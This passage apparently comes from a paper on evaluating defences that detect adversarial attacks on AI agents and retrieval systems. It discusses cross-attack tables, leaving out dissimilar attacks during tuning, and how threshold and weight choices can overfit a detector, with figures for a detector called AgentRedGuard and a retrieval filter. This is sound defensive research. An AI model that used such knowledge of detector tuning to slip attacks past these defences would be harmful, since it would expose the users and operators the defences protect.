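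When the score is fixed, the developer can fill in a full cross-attack table by scoring each test set once and counting how many scores exceed each threshold. Settings that change the score require retraining, which for AgentRedGuard took less than 15 minutes per version on one graphics processor. Full tables are less practical for large models, and for adaptive attacks that take hours per input. In those cases, developers could leave out a few dissimilar attacks instead of all of them in turn. Adding near-copies would gain little, since *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* considers two nearly identical attacks less useful than two different ones.

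Finally, a single threshold has little room to overfit to individual attack examples, but its value can still greatly affect detection. In the example, the choice between thresholds 1 and 2 determines whether the defence detects 84% or 50% of B. Many defences also have more than one setting. The retrieval filter in the LightRAG study uses a ranking formula with six weights, and a developer who tuned all six on attack examples would have far more room to fit the defence to those attacks.
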